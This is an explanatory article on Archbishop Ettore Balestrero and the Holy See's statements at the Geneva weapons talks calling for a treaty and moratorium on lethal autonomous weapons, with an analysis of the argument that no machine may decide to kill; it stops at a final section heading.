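# Archbishop Ettore Balestrero and the Holy See's statements on lethal autonomous weapons

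## Who is Archbishop Balestrero, and what position did he inherit?

Ettore Balestrero is an Italian archbishop who has represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in Geneva since June 2023. In the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, he has asked states for a legally binding treaty and, until one exists, an immediate moratorium on developing and using such weapons. His predecessors developed most of this position in the ten years before his appointment.

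Balestrero was born in Genoa in 1966 to an American mother and went to law school before he trained for the priesthood. He took a doctorate in canon law and joined the Holy See's diplomatic service in 1996. After postings in Korea, Mongolia and the Netherlands, he moved in 2001 to the Secretariat of State, the Vatican department that conducts foreign relations. Pope Benedict XVI made him undersecretary for relations with states in 2009, in effect a deputy foreign minister. In that job he represented the Vatican before Moneyval, the Council of Europe body that evaluates defences against money laundering. Moneyval's evaluators reported in July 2012 that the Vatican had improved a good deal but still had problems to fix, and Balestrero accepted their findings.

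Benedict sent him to Colombia in February 2013 as nuncio, or papal ambassador. There he supported the government's talks with the FARC guerrillas and the peace agreement of November 2016. In 2018 the Holy See moved him to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the previous nuncio had become persona non grata for criticising President Joseph Kabila. Pope Francis appointed him to Geneva on 21 June 2023. He still holds the post. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat marks International Day for the Abolition of Slavery* identifies him as Permanent Observer in its report of a Mass at which he preached on 2 December 2026.

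### An observer at the United Nations, a party to the weapons treaty

The Holy See is not a member state of the United Nations. It has Permanent Observers in Geneva and New York, who hold the rank of ambassador and can attend meetings and speak but not vote. Their statements present the Holy See's position. In a long statement on LAWS, Balestrero made his requests using the phrases "For the Holy See" and "this Delegation" (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*). He marks his own opinions as personal. For example, at an evening event in November 2026, he said of "preventive peace", the idea that states can take steps against war before they agree on everything, that "I personally do not see it as the ultimate goal" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat speaks of importance of ‘preventive peace’*).

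His standing is different in the weapons talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty against arms that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The Holy See joined the CCW in its own name, as a High Contracting Party, so it has the same legal standing there as any state and can submit working papers and take part in decisions. The parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a proposal passes if no party objects. This rule makes the Holy See formally equal to the United States or Russia, but it also lets either of them block anything the Holy See proposes.

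The parties meet once a year, usually in November, and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. They adopted their first mandate to discuss LAWS in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is open to all of them. The GGE met twice in 2026, for a week in March and a week from the end of August, according to its United Nations (2026) agenda. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the last session, the chair says its task is to formulate "by consensus a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument, and to report to the Review Conference. The GGE does not negotiate a treaty itself, and the parties would have to agree, again by consensus, to start negotiating after it reports.

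Delegations to the group accepted 11 guiding principles despite "fundamentally different perceptions" of the problem, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. They have not agreed on the question that matters most to the Holy See, which is whether to adopt a new legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that at the GGE session of September and October 2021, most CCW parties wanted one, while a minority held that existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, was enough. Because the group decides by consensus, a minority can block a new instrument.

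### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed definition of LAWS. Many start from the International Committee of the Red Cross's broad working definition, which covers any weapon designed to select and engage targets without needing human intervention after activation. In the 2018 news report *Vatican official*, Glatz counted the land mine as the first weapon of this kind.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records governments' disagreements over how to define these weapons. Some want to keep the word "lethal"; others object that lethality depends on how soldiers use a weapon and has no basis in humanitarian law. Only some tie the definition to artificial intelligence. Several would exclude automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have been in service for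 decades without legal controversy. A few think negotiators need not wait for a definition because they could settle it while writing the prohibitions.

Human control is just as contested. Many states insist on it, and the report lists what they think it requires: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to change the mission or switch the system off. But the report also notes the view that no single standard of control would suit every weapon. So when a Vatican diplomat asks for "meaningful" control, delegations disagree about what that means.

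### The position before 2023

The Holy See's concern with autonomous weapons grew out of its concern with drones. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, Permanent Observer from 2003 to 2016, told the CCW parties in November 2013 that the two, "although distinct, share much the same humanitarian implications" (Tomasi, 2013, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*). A year later, he told them that a mandate on LAWS did not excuse them from discussing armed drones, which were already in use (Holy See, 2014).

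His main speech on LAWS came in between, on 13 May 2014, at the first of the informal expert meetings. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) printed it in full. Tomasi warned against placing "a machine in the position of deciding over life and death", and said that even well-programmed machines that complied with humanitarian law could not replace people in such decisions. He gave two arguments. The first was that the law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh military gain against human suffering, and that neither task reduces to programming. Better software could in principle disprove this, but his second argument would still hold. Even a weapon with an "ethical governor", software that checks each action against the rules, would leave no human involved in the decision to kill. He added that people have an inborn aversion to taking life, which sometimes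 leads them to show mercy in war.

In the rest of the speech, Tomasi warned that going to war would be politically easier for a government that risked none of its own soldiers, and that other states would copy the weapons once large states had built them. If a machine broke the law, an "accountability vacuum" would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently responsible. Tomasi wanted governments to act early, as they had with the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but he asked only for "a multilateral approach" and did not use the word ban. Behind the scenes, the mission worked from the beginning for a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning LAWS, according to de La Rochefoucauld's introduction to *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a 2017 collection of the mission's early texts that she edited with Saldi. The diplomats in Geneva were applying general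 principles to weapons that, she remarks, Catholic social teaching had not previously dealt with.

The collection contains the April 2015 paper in which the mission first set out a prohibition at length. The mission wanted to ban any system that has lethal capacity and can escape effective human control, and it stated that it did not propose to ban autonomy as such. For this purpose, it defined an autonomous weapon as one capable of "innovating", meaning that it could behave in ways the responsible user had neither foreseen nor prescribed. The ban could also cover an automatic weapon with little autonomy if its operators might lose control of it.

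The mission cited three dangers to justify the prohibition. Commanders could blame technical failures to escape responsibility. War would lose the human contact from which compassion and reconciliation can come. Political leaders might end up deciding nothing because their own machines act too fast for them. The mission also drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas for the idea of prudence, the ability to apply a general rule to a particular case, which sometimes means breaking the letter of a rule to preserve its purpose. It asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

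The paper addresses a serious objection, that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear or revenge and a machine feels neither. The mission replied that a soldier well trained in law and human values can reduce the barbarity of war. That is probably true, but it compares the machine with a well-trained soldier, when the objection was about soldiers who commit atrocities.

Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič took over in February 2016 and within two months had put the request for prohibition to the CCW itself. The working paper his mission submitted that April defined an autonomous weapon more broadly, as one that identifies and selects a target and triggers action against it without human supervision. It also set three conditions for real human control of a partly autonomous robot. Someone must be able to disable the autonomous mode at any time. The robot's surroundings must be closed and fully known,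 including the people in them and the events likely to occur. All its possible behaviours must be known in advance, which excludes machines that can reprogram themselves. The mission illustrated the last condition with an unarmed robot sent to repair a nuclear power plant. The perimeter is well marked, yet nobody would want a robot there that might rewrite its own instructions. Some machines could meet these conditions, though an army would struggle to meet them in a city.

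In his speech on 11 April 2016, Jurkovič said that governments had usually restricted weapons after a catastrophe, citing nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. He argued that this time they should act first, and that the CCW "should make a courageous decision" to prohibit LAWS before they became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare". On 22 November 2018, Glatz reported, he repeated the request in nearly the same words, this time calling for a "courageous and enlightened" decision.

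Jurkovič left in June 2021, and the Holy See had no Permanent Observer in Geneva for the next six months. The mission still issued a statement to the GGE on 3 August about "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini drones", which Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) summarised. The statement updated the mission's technical argument by warning that a system trained on limited data may acquire an unnoticed bias and misidentify its targets, with high risks for civilians in cities. Such a system might also come to attack non-combatants because that is efficient. Catholic World Report's *Vatican* (2021) cited a 2020 paper for a US Air Force research centre in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn also stressed the dangers of armed, fully autonomous swarms.

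The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, just after the GGE failed to agree on a way forward. Monsignor John Putzer, the chargé d'affaires, spoke for the Holy See. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* reports his disappointment and names the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia among the countries resisting regulation. Putzer asked for negotiations on a binding instrument and, in the meantime, a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS. These are also the two main requests of Balestrero, who was appointed eighteen months later.

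Putzer also used three adjectives to describe the kind of human supervision the Holy See had in mind. "Adequate" supervision is enough to preserve ethical principles and secure compliance with humanitarian law. "Meaningful" supervision keeps the human person as the reference point even where no specific rule applies. Here he invoked the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that protects people in cases the treaties do not cover. (The legal scholar Diego Mauri has since examined the whole position through that clause, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.) "Consistent" supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the purpose its human authority has set, which restates the 2015 objection to "innovating" machines. None of the three terms defines how much supervision is enough, which is what the delegations were arguing about.

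The mission submitted a working paper to the same conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework* for LAWS (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). The title describes a shift from explaining why the weapons are wrong to turning the objections into rules that states could apply. Balestrero cited the paper in August 2024 to support his statement that no set of algorithms can replicate human moral judgement.

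The new proposal in December 2021 was an international organisation for artificial intelligence. Putzer said it would facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses and guarantee every state the right to take part. The wording is close to Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the same kind of exchange for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, states without nuclear weapons agree under that treaty not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Putzer's proposal, as Zengarini reported it, included the exchange but not the inspections, so the organisation would complement a weapons treaty but could not enforce one. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, repeated the proposal to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023)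 also described its aim as scientific and technological exchange for peaceful uses.

Pope Francis appointed Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu to Geneva on the final day of the 2021 conference. The Holy See's fullest request during his tenure came from its New York mission, at the General Assembly session that opened in September 2022. The mission asked for "the consideration of a moratorium" while states negotiated an instrument that would prohibit LAWS that target human beings and guarantee that all weapons systems stay under meaningful human control. This request was more specific than Jurkovič's call to prohibit LAWS outright, but its wording on the moratorium was softer than that of Balestrero's later request for an "immediate" one.

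*The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, quotes Nwachukwu's 2023 warning that these technologies were spreading and that the sides in several wars were using them more and more. Tomasi had said almost the same thing in November 2014 about armed drones controlled by human pilots. Nwachukwu left in March 2023, and Balestrero was appointed in June.

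## What has he asked states to do?

On 26 August 2024, Balestrero asked the GGE for a binding treaty on LAWS and a moratorium until the treaty exists. His other well-documented speech to the group, in March 2024, was less specific.

In November 2023, at their first annual meeting after his appointment, the CCW parties gave the GGE the mandate that ran until 2026. No text is available of anything he said at that meeting or at the next one, in November 2024.

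### March 2024: prohibitions and regulations

On 4 March 2024 Balestrero spoke in the GGE's general exchange of views. According to the Vatican News account, carried in Spanish by Periódico Avenida (2024), he called it urgent for the group to work specifically on prohibiting and regulating weapons systems based on their degree of autonomy. He also wanted human supervision of AI-equipped weapons to be adequate, meaningful and constant, almost exactly the adjectives Putzer had used in 2021. Neither this account nor Merlo's shorter English one, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), mentions a treaty or a moratorium.

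Jurkovič had asked the parties simply to prohibit LAWS. Balestrero's wording leaves room for an agreement that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, which diplomats in these talks call a two-tier approach. This is acceptable to more states than a total ban. But it requires deciding how much autonomy is too much, and neither account records what limit Balestrero would set.

He cited armed drones, including kamikaze drones and swarms, as the reason for urgency. In his view, their spread had weakened people's sense of the devastation they cause and of who is responsible for it. He also repeated the mission's 2021 warning about unnoticed bias in systems that learn from data.

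Balestrero told the group that the final aim is the abolition of war. He asked for rules on weapons only as an interim measure, since such rules assume that wars will continue. This aim also shaped his reply to the claim that smarter weapons spare civilians. He said that more sophisticated arms are not a lasting solution, even when their makers intend to reduce collateral damage, but he did not dispute that they might reduce it. A government could therefore agree with all of this and still want more precise weapons for as long as wars continue.

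### August 2024: a treaty, and a moratorium until then

By the time the GGE met again in August, Pope Francis had urged G7 leaders to reconsider the development and use of autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". Balestrero opened with that passage. He then said it was "of the utmost urgency" to agree on a binding treaty, and asked for "an immediate moratorium" on developing or using the weapons until the treaty was ready.

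These requests went well beyond those recorded in accounts of the March speech, but they were not new for the Holy See. Putzer had made both in December 2021, and the National Catholic Register, a US newspaper, headlined its report on the August speech *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). The moratorium is wider than Pope Francis's appeal in one respect, because Francis spoke of banning use and Balestrero wanted development to stop as well.

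As a first step, a pause would keep armies from buying the weapons and building their plans around them while states negotiate a treaty. If they did, the treaty would have to take away something that governments already rely on. States had been discussing these weapons under the CCW for ten years, and Balestrero justified the urgency by "the pace of technological advancements".

He did not say who should declare the moratorium or how to check compliance. The CCW parties could declare it only by consensus, so any state able to block a treaty could also block the moratorium. His wording does not rule out governments stopping on their own or in groups, but each would then worry about rivals that carried on. Compliance would be especially hard to check for development, since much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software.

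### Which weapons, and how much control?

In the rest of the August speech, Balestrero responded to the "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that the GGE's chair revised from session to session. He supported the chair's plan to analyse what autonomous weapons do and how they work. He thought the analysis would help to identify systems "wholly or partially incompatible" with humanitarian law and other existing obligations, and then to set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly, while taking into account broader ethical considerations".

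In March he had wanted to sort weapons by their degree of autonomy. Here the test is whether they can be used lawfully, and the two can give different answers. A warship's missile defence may find and hit incoming missiles with no human help and still be lawful on the open sea. A rule based on autonomy alone might forbid it, while a rule based on humanitarian law would not. (The Holy See's working paper of November 2026 uses another test again: InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that it repeats the call for a moratorium and a treaty and asks for a ban on systems that select people as targets.)

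Sorting weapons by lawfulness is diplomatically useful because states wary of new rules can accept it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, lists the papers submitted by governments in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). One is a set of draft articles from the United States, the United Kingdom and nine other countries, with prohibitions "on the basis of international humanitarian law".

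A list of unlawful systems would make existing humanitarian law clearer and easier to apply, but it might not prohibit anything that is now allowed, because the law already forbids using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The Holy See would object even to a machine that obeyed the law perfectly. Whether Balestrero's request covers such a machine depends on his closing phrase about "broader ethical considerations", and he did not say which additional weapons those considerations would rule out.

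He also welcomed the draft's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of both. The request was reasonable, since two governments could sign a treaty requiring appropriate control and mean different things by it. One might insist that an officer approve each strike, while the other might be satisfied if an officer had switched the weapon on and set the area where it could search for targets. Balestrero did not define either term in this speech, although his mission had proposed fairly exact conditions in 2016.

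### Battlefields as testing grounds

Balestrero also complained that battlefields were "becoming testing grounds for more and more sophisticated weapons", which he called "profoundly distressing". He named no war, but the Catholic news site Crux connected the remark with Ukraine and Gaza. It cited a *New York Times* report from July 2024 in which Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that autonomous drones had struck Russian targets. At that time, a person still had to lock the drones on to a target. In Gaza, Israel was using an AI system called Habsora to identify places to bomb.

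These examples show how much the scope of a moratorium would depend on its definitions. A drone that only flies itself to a target would fall outside the usual description of LAWS if a person chose the target. Habsora proposes targets but does not attack them. A moratorium confined to LAWS would probably have allowed much of the testing in both wars, unless negotiators had defined the weapons broadly.

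Balestrero saw hope in public opinion. He praised an April 2024 conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, and described the growing concern about such weapons as a "conscience publique" that states could not ignore. The French phrase means public conscience, one of the standards to which the Martens Clause appeals. He did not name the clause, but his audience of disarmament diplomats would have recognised the reference.

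Crux credited Balestrero with saying that no machine should ever decide to take a human life, and with a line about safeguarding "a space for proper human control". These are among the best-known words from the speech, but both passages are footnoted quotations from Francis's speech to the G7. The request for a moratorium and the complaint about testing grounds are Balestrero's own.

### Fewer chances to speak in 2025 and 2026

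The GGE spent much of 2025 on the question he had raised about control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *GGE on autonomous weapons engages in interactive discussions* (2025), delegations at the March session came to better understand the reasons for one another's positions, particularly on human control, though they still disagreed. The chair wrote a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that joins the two terms Balestrero had wanted clarified. "Context-appropriate" allows the standard to vary with the situation, so the phrase alone does not settle how much control is enough. Delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

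No text by Balestrero is available from either session. The UN's page for the year, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2025), has only one statement, a joint one by several states. None of the seven numbered working papers on Reaching Critical Will's list came from the Holy See. The UN posts a delegation's statement only if the delegation submits it, so he may well have spoken anyway.

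At the September session, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, names 44 states that endorsed the written version, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. The Holy See is not on her list, which is a little surprising because it had called a treaty urgent. Varella does not discuss its absence, but it may have had doubts about the draft or preferred to speak for itself.

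The annual meeting of the parties in November 2025 was shortened from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate, so they had no chance to argue for their positions, and adopted the administrative decisions they needed, including the dates of the 2026 meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) includes only the chair and the United States as speakers. Varella adds that it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 Review Conference, which did not surprise her because some states had used procedural objections to prevent substantive debate at past meetings.

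The GGE also set aside less time for general speeches. Balestrero delivered both of his 2024 statements in general exchanges of views. When the group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that, as had been his practice at previous sessions, he would not hold a general exchange. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegations that their positions were "largely known or even well known" and that they had the room for only 30 more hours. He wanted them to comment on particular paragraphs of the draft. He had also held several rounds of informal consultations with the parties in June and August. No text of any contribution by Balestrero to either 2026 session is available. If he did contribute, he may have addressed the wording of a paragraph rather than the Holy See's position as a whole.

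### The same request from other Vatican diplomats

Other Vatican diplomats repeated the request during this period, including Archbishop Gallagher at the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025. He supported "an immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS" and a legally binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death "under meaningful human control" (Holy See, 2025). Gallagher's description of the treaty is more specific than Balestrero's sentence of August 2024, which gives only the treaty's legal form.

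In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho represented the Holy See at the high-level segment of the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva that includes all the nuclear powers. Crux (2026) quotes him as saying that a moratorium on developing and using LAWS "should be established immediately" and that it is fundamental "to retain human control and judgement in the use of force". He also told the conference that years of stalemate had deprived it of its purpose of negotiating disarmament agreements.

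Pacho, not Balestrero, gave the speech, although both men speak for the Holy See in Geneva. It came at an unpromising time, a month after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the American armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning".

### AI in other Geneva forums

On 23 July 2024, a month before his August speech, Balestrero raised a related danger at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that hypersonic weapons, missiles with evasive trajectories and submarine drones make nuclear use more likely because they leave leaders less time to decide. He added that digital technology makes command, early-warning and launch systems vulnerable, and called this "particularly worrisome when autonomous components are integrated into nuclear weapons systems".

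Balestrero cited a July 2022 Holy See paper that covered the subject. He asked the nuclear powers to negotiate cuts in their stockpiles and called for binding limits on all nuclear weapons and delivery systems. He made no separate request about autonomy, such as asking states to pledge that a person must authorise every launch.

Balestrero's June 2025 speech on landmines (*Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, 2025) and his September 2025 statement on cluster munitions do not mention AI or autonomy. If he has spoken about AI at the Human Rights Council, no text of the speech is available.

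In an interview from about September 2025, National Catholic Register's *From AI to Outer Space*, Balestrero described his mission's work on AI. He said the subject comes up in the Geneva bodies that deal with human rights, health, labour, telecommunications and trade, as well as in the Conference on Disarmament. In 2024 his mission held a colloquium on AI for diplomats and international organisations, the first by any diplomatic mission in the city. He expected AI to do some good for peace by helping to spot growing tensions and monitor human rights violations, though it could also spread disinformation. On "killer robots", he asked how the world could avoid handing "the decision on the lives of thousands of people" to a weapon's algorithms. He did not answer the question or repeat his request for a treaty.

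He has twice spoken publicly on AI mainly as the pope's messenger. In July 2025, he read a message from Pope Leo XIV to the AI for Good summit (Vatican City State, 2025). On 8 July 2026, he read another and then moderated a panel on *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's encyclical about AI (FCIV, *Holy See brings Magnifica Humanitas to the AI for Good Summit*, 2026). Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed both messages.

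The day before that panel, Balestrero made a statement at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to *Holy See* (de Carvalho, 2026), he wanted human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes, and he did not want speed and efficiency to count for more than the effect on people's lives. He warned that a few powerful corporations controlled too much of the technology. He added that governance did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake".

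De Carvalho does not mention weapons in the speech, but part of it bears on a question he left open in August 2024. He told the GGE then that an autonomous weapon cannot be morally responsible, but did not say who should answer for what it does. In July 2026 he said that responsibility must stay with human decision-makers. Drawing on the encyclical, he asked for enough transparency to trace it "from developers to deployers" at every stage of a system's life. Applied to a weapon, that would extend responsibility to the engineers and the manufacturer as well as the commander. He did not go that far in either of his documented speeches to the GGE.

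## Why does he say that no machine may decide to kill?

Balestrero argues that killing a person calls for a moral decision and that a machine cannot make one. He set this out in a few paragraphs of his August 2024 speech to the GGE, largely by quoting Pope Francis. The argument has four steps:

1. A decision to kill requires moral judgement, which weighs values and duties as well as outcomes.
2. A machine makes algorithmic choices, which are not decisions.
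3. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does.
4. Handing a machine the decision to kill therefore offends human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

He did not explain the words about accuracy, but they follow from the rest of the argument, because none of its steps depends on how often a machine makes mistakes.

### Choosing and deciding

The distinction between a choice and a decision comes from Francis's speech to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024. He said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference (Holy See Press Office, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, 2024). People choose too, but they can also decide, and a decision "demands a practical evaluation". Francis linked this ability to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.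 He added that an ethical decision considers both an action's outcomes and "the values at stake and the duties that derive from those values".

Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a riverbank and attack enemy soldiers. Its camera finds two. One is carrying a radio, and the other is washing a shirt, with a rifle on the grass behind him. The software compares both images with its training data, scores the radio operator higher as a target, and fires. It has made a choice in Francis's sense. The choice is probably lawful, since the law of war allows attacks on able-bodied enemy soldiers who have not surrendered, even when they are resting.

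An officer watching the same pictures could ask whether either man needs to die. If the enemy is about to withdraw and the death would gain nothing, the officer could hold fire. Programmers could add a rule against firing on withdrawing troops, but they would be deciding in advance for a whole class of people, without considering either man.

Francis's best-known sentence, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", fits a little awkwardly with his own terms, because if machines cannot decide anything, there is no need to forbid them to decide. It makes more sense as a ban on letting an algorithm's choice replace a human decision. In the example, a man has died, perhaps without anyone deciding that he should.

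### Where the premises come from

In a 2021 statement quoted by National Catholic Register, the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva said that the human capacity for moral judgement "is more than a complex collection of algorithms". Francis later used nearly the same words in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, where he also wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. Balestrero quoted that message to the GGE in March 2024. According to Merlo, he added that machines, "being objects and not subjects", cannot think, feel, decide or answer for their actions.

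In his G7 speech, the pope added the distinction between choices and decisions, and the claim that human dignity depends on people keeping control over the choices AI programs make. By August, Balestrero could therefore cite the pope for almost every step of his argument, but still credited the claim about algorithms to his own mission.

Two later Vatican texts developed the argument. The first was *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI by the departments for doctrine and for culture, which the Holy See Press Office (2025) released in January 2025. Unlike the 2024 speeches, it gives an account of intelligence. AI researchers usually define intelligence by the tasks a system can perform, but the note treats it as a faculty of the whole person, who has a body, relationships and a conscience. The note also warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that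 war must be a last resort.

The second was Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented in May 2026. Leo wrote that no computational system can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil". He also widened the prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his rule that nobody may delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". A process can be opaque even when a person gives the final approval, so an officer who approves a target without knowing why the software proposed it might break Leo's rule, even though the weapon would not be autonomous.

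Leo also called for a chain of responsibility from designers to users, which Balestrero took up in July 2026. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) lists this point first in its summary of Leo's limits on force.

### Can calculation amount to moral judgement?

The Holy See's working paper of November 2026 states the claim about machines most bluntly: they "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). The news accounts attribute the paper to the Holy See and do not name Balestrero as its author.

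It is hard to see what evidence could count against this claim. Suppose experienced officers reviewed thousands of simulated attacks without knowing who had controlled each one, and consistently preferred the machine's judgement to that of good human commanders. The Holy See would not have to concede anything, because the machine would still have no conscience. The phrase "cannot be replicated" rests on a view of what a person is, although it sounds like a prediction about engineering. Someone who thinks judgement is just the ability to respond well to reasons will reject that view, and no performance test will settle the disagreement.

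Francis offered one reason that sounds more testable. He told the G7 that algorithms can examine only what people have put into numbers, and he gave the example of software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. He said that human beings keep developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. But a statistical system can allow for surprise by lowering the confidence of its predictions, and human judges also misread people.

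The best reply does not rely on machines being less able than people. We would not let a machine sentence a defendant merely because its sentences matched those of good judges. Many people would say that the defendant is owed a hearing by someone who understands what prison is and has to give reasons. On this view, a person whom an army is about to kill has a similar claim, as far as war allows. This argument is about what people owe one another, and a reader can accept it without Catholic theology. I would not call it proved, since soldiers at war give their targets nothing like a hearing.

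*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a military source, supports part of the claim. It distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement and denies that technical compliance is enough for ethical conduct in war. Leo wanted developers to instil "values and sound judgment" in AI systems as far as possible. He evidently thought that a machine could behave better or worse, but that even good behaviour would not entitle it to kill.

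### Has the commander already decided?

Few people dispute that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. The dispute is over whether this matters. The US government's view is roughly that the officer who launches the weapon can answer for it, and may already have made the decision that Francis required. ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* quotes a Department of Defense paper of March 2026, according to which human judgement does not require manual control of a weapon, only "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use it. In the riverbank example, a commander chose the place, the hour and the kind of target.

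The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), still treats such a drone as autonomous, because a weapon can count as autonomous under its wording even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. But this classification does not show that the commander's decision was inadequate.

Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training and a humanitarian worker, tries to show this in a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. Owuamanam (2026) accepts that a person may authorise the weapon's deployment, but objects that nobody "holds that death in conscience" at the moment someone dies. As it stands, this objection also applies to artillery, because a crew firing at a point on a map does not see who dies, yet most critics of autonomous weapons do not want to ban artillery.

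A better reply is based on what the commander knew. An artillery officer picks a place and a time, and can find out who is likely to be there. A commander who sends a drone to search a district for six hours has approved the killing of anyone who fits a description, in circumstances that may change after launch. The larger the area and the longer the search, the less the commander has decided about any particular death. So the American answer is fairly convincing for a weapon that operates for a few minutes in a place its operators know well, but much weaker for one that searches a large area for hours.

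Responsibility raises a further difficulty for the Holy See. If Leo's chain of responsibility from designers to users worked, someone would always answer for a wrongful death, and it would matter less that the machine cannot. The Holy See would then have to rely on its claim that a person must make the decision, whoever is blamed afterwards.

### What if machines killed fewer civilians?

If human crews killed 20 civilians in every hundred attacks and autonomous weapons killed five, an army that followed Balestrero's argument would still have to use the crews. In every hundred attacks, 15 more civilians would die, and they have dignity too. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* describes the problem well, noting that when people accept avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety", their restraint has an ethical downside.

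One answer is that the comparison leaves out a third option. Officers could keep the decision to fire and use the same sensors and software to warn them about civilians or to call off an attack. That would probably save many of the 15, but not all of them where a person reacts too slowly, for instance against a swarm of incoming drones.

Another answer is that autonomous weapons could lead to more attacks. Human Rights Watch reports both popes' argument that delegating lethal decisions shields leaders from the moral weight of what they do. If that made governments more willing to fight, and they launched four times as many attacks, the machines would kill 20 civilians for every 20 that the crews would have killed, and their advantage would be gone. This is a serious possibility, but it rests on a prediction about governments that could be wrong.

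If it did, the Holy See would have to say that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives overall. Many people already believe this about torture. It is hard to explain, though, why an algorithm wrongs its victim more than an unguided shell does. Leo's phrase about "reducing victims to data" suggests that the wrong lies in the machine handling a person as a pattern to match, when no one has considered that person as a human being. The hardest question for the argument is whether this outweighs 15 lives, and Balestrero has not addressed it in his documented speeches.

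### Do the laws of war require human virtues?

The 2026 working paper also argues, according to InfoVaticana, that applying the legal principles of distinction and proportionality requires unique and irreplaceable human virtues. If so, an autonomous weapon could not comply with law that already binds every state.

The argument is stronger for proportionality, the weighing of military gain against civilian harm, than for distinction, because there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed bridge with the deaths of three children. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which software may do well, but it also involves harder questions, such as whether a man with a raised arm is surrendering.

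Still, the law regulates conduct and does not require virtue. A cruel officer who spares civilians only from fear of a court martial has complied with it. The Holy See could reply that the law places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and so assumes that a person makes the evaluation. That is a good reading of the law, but a commander might make that evaluation before launch.

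### Public conscience and the Martens clause

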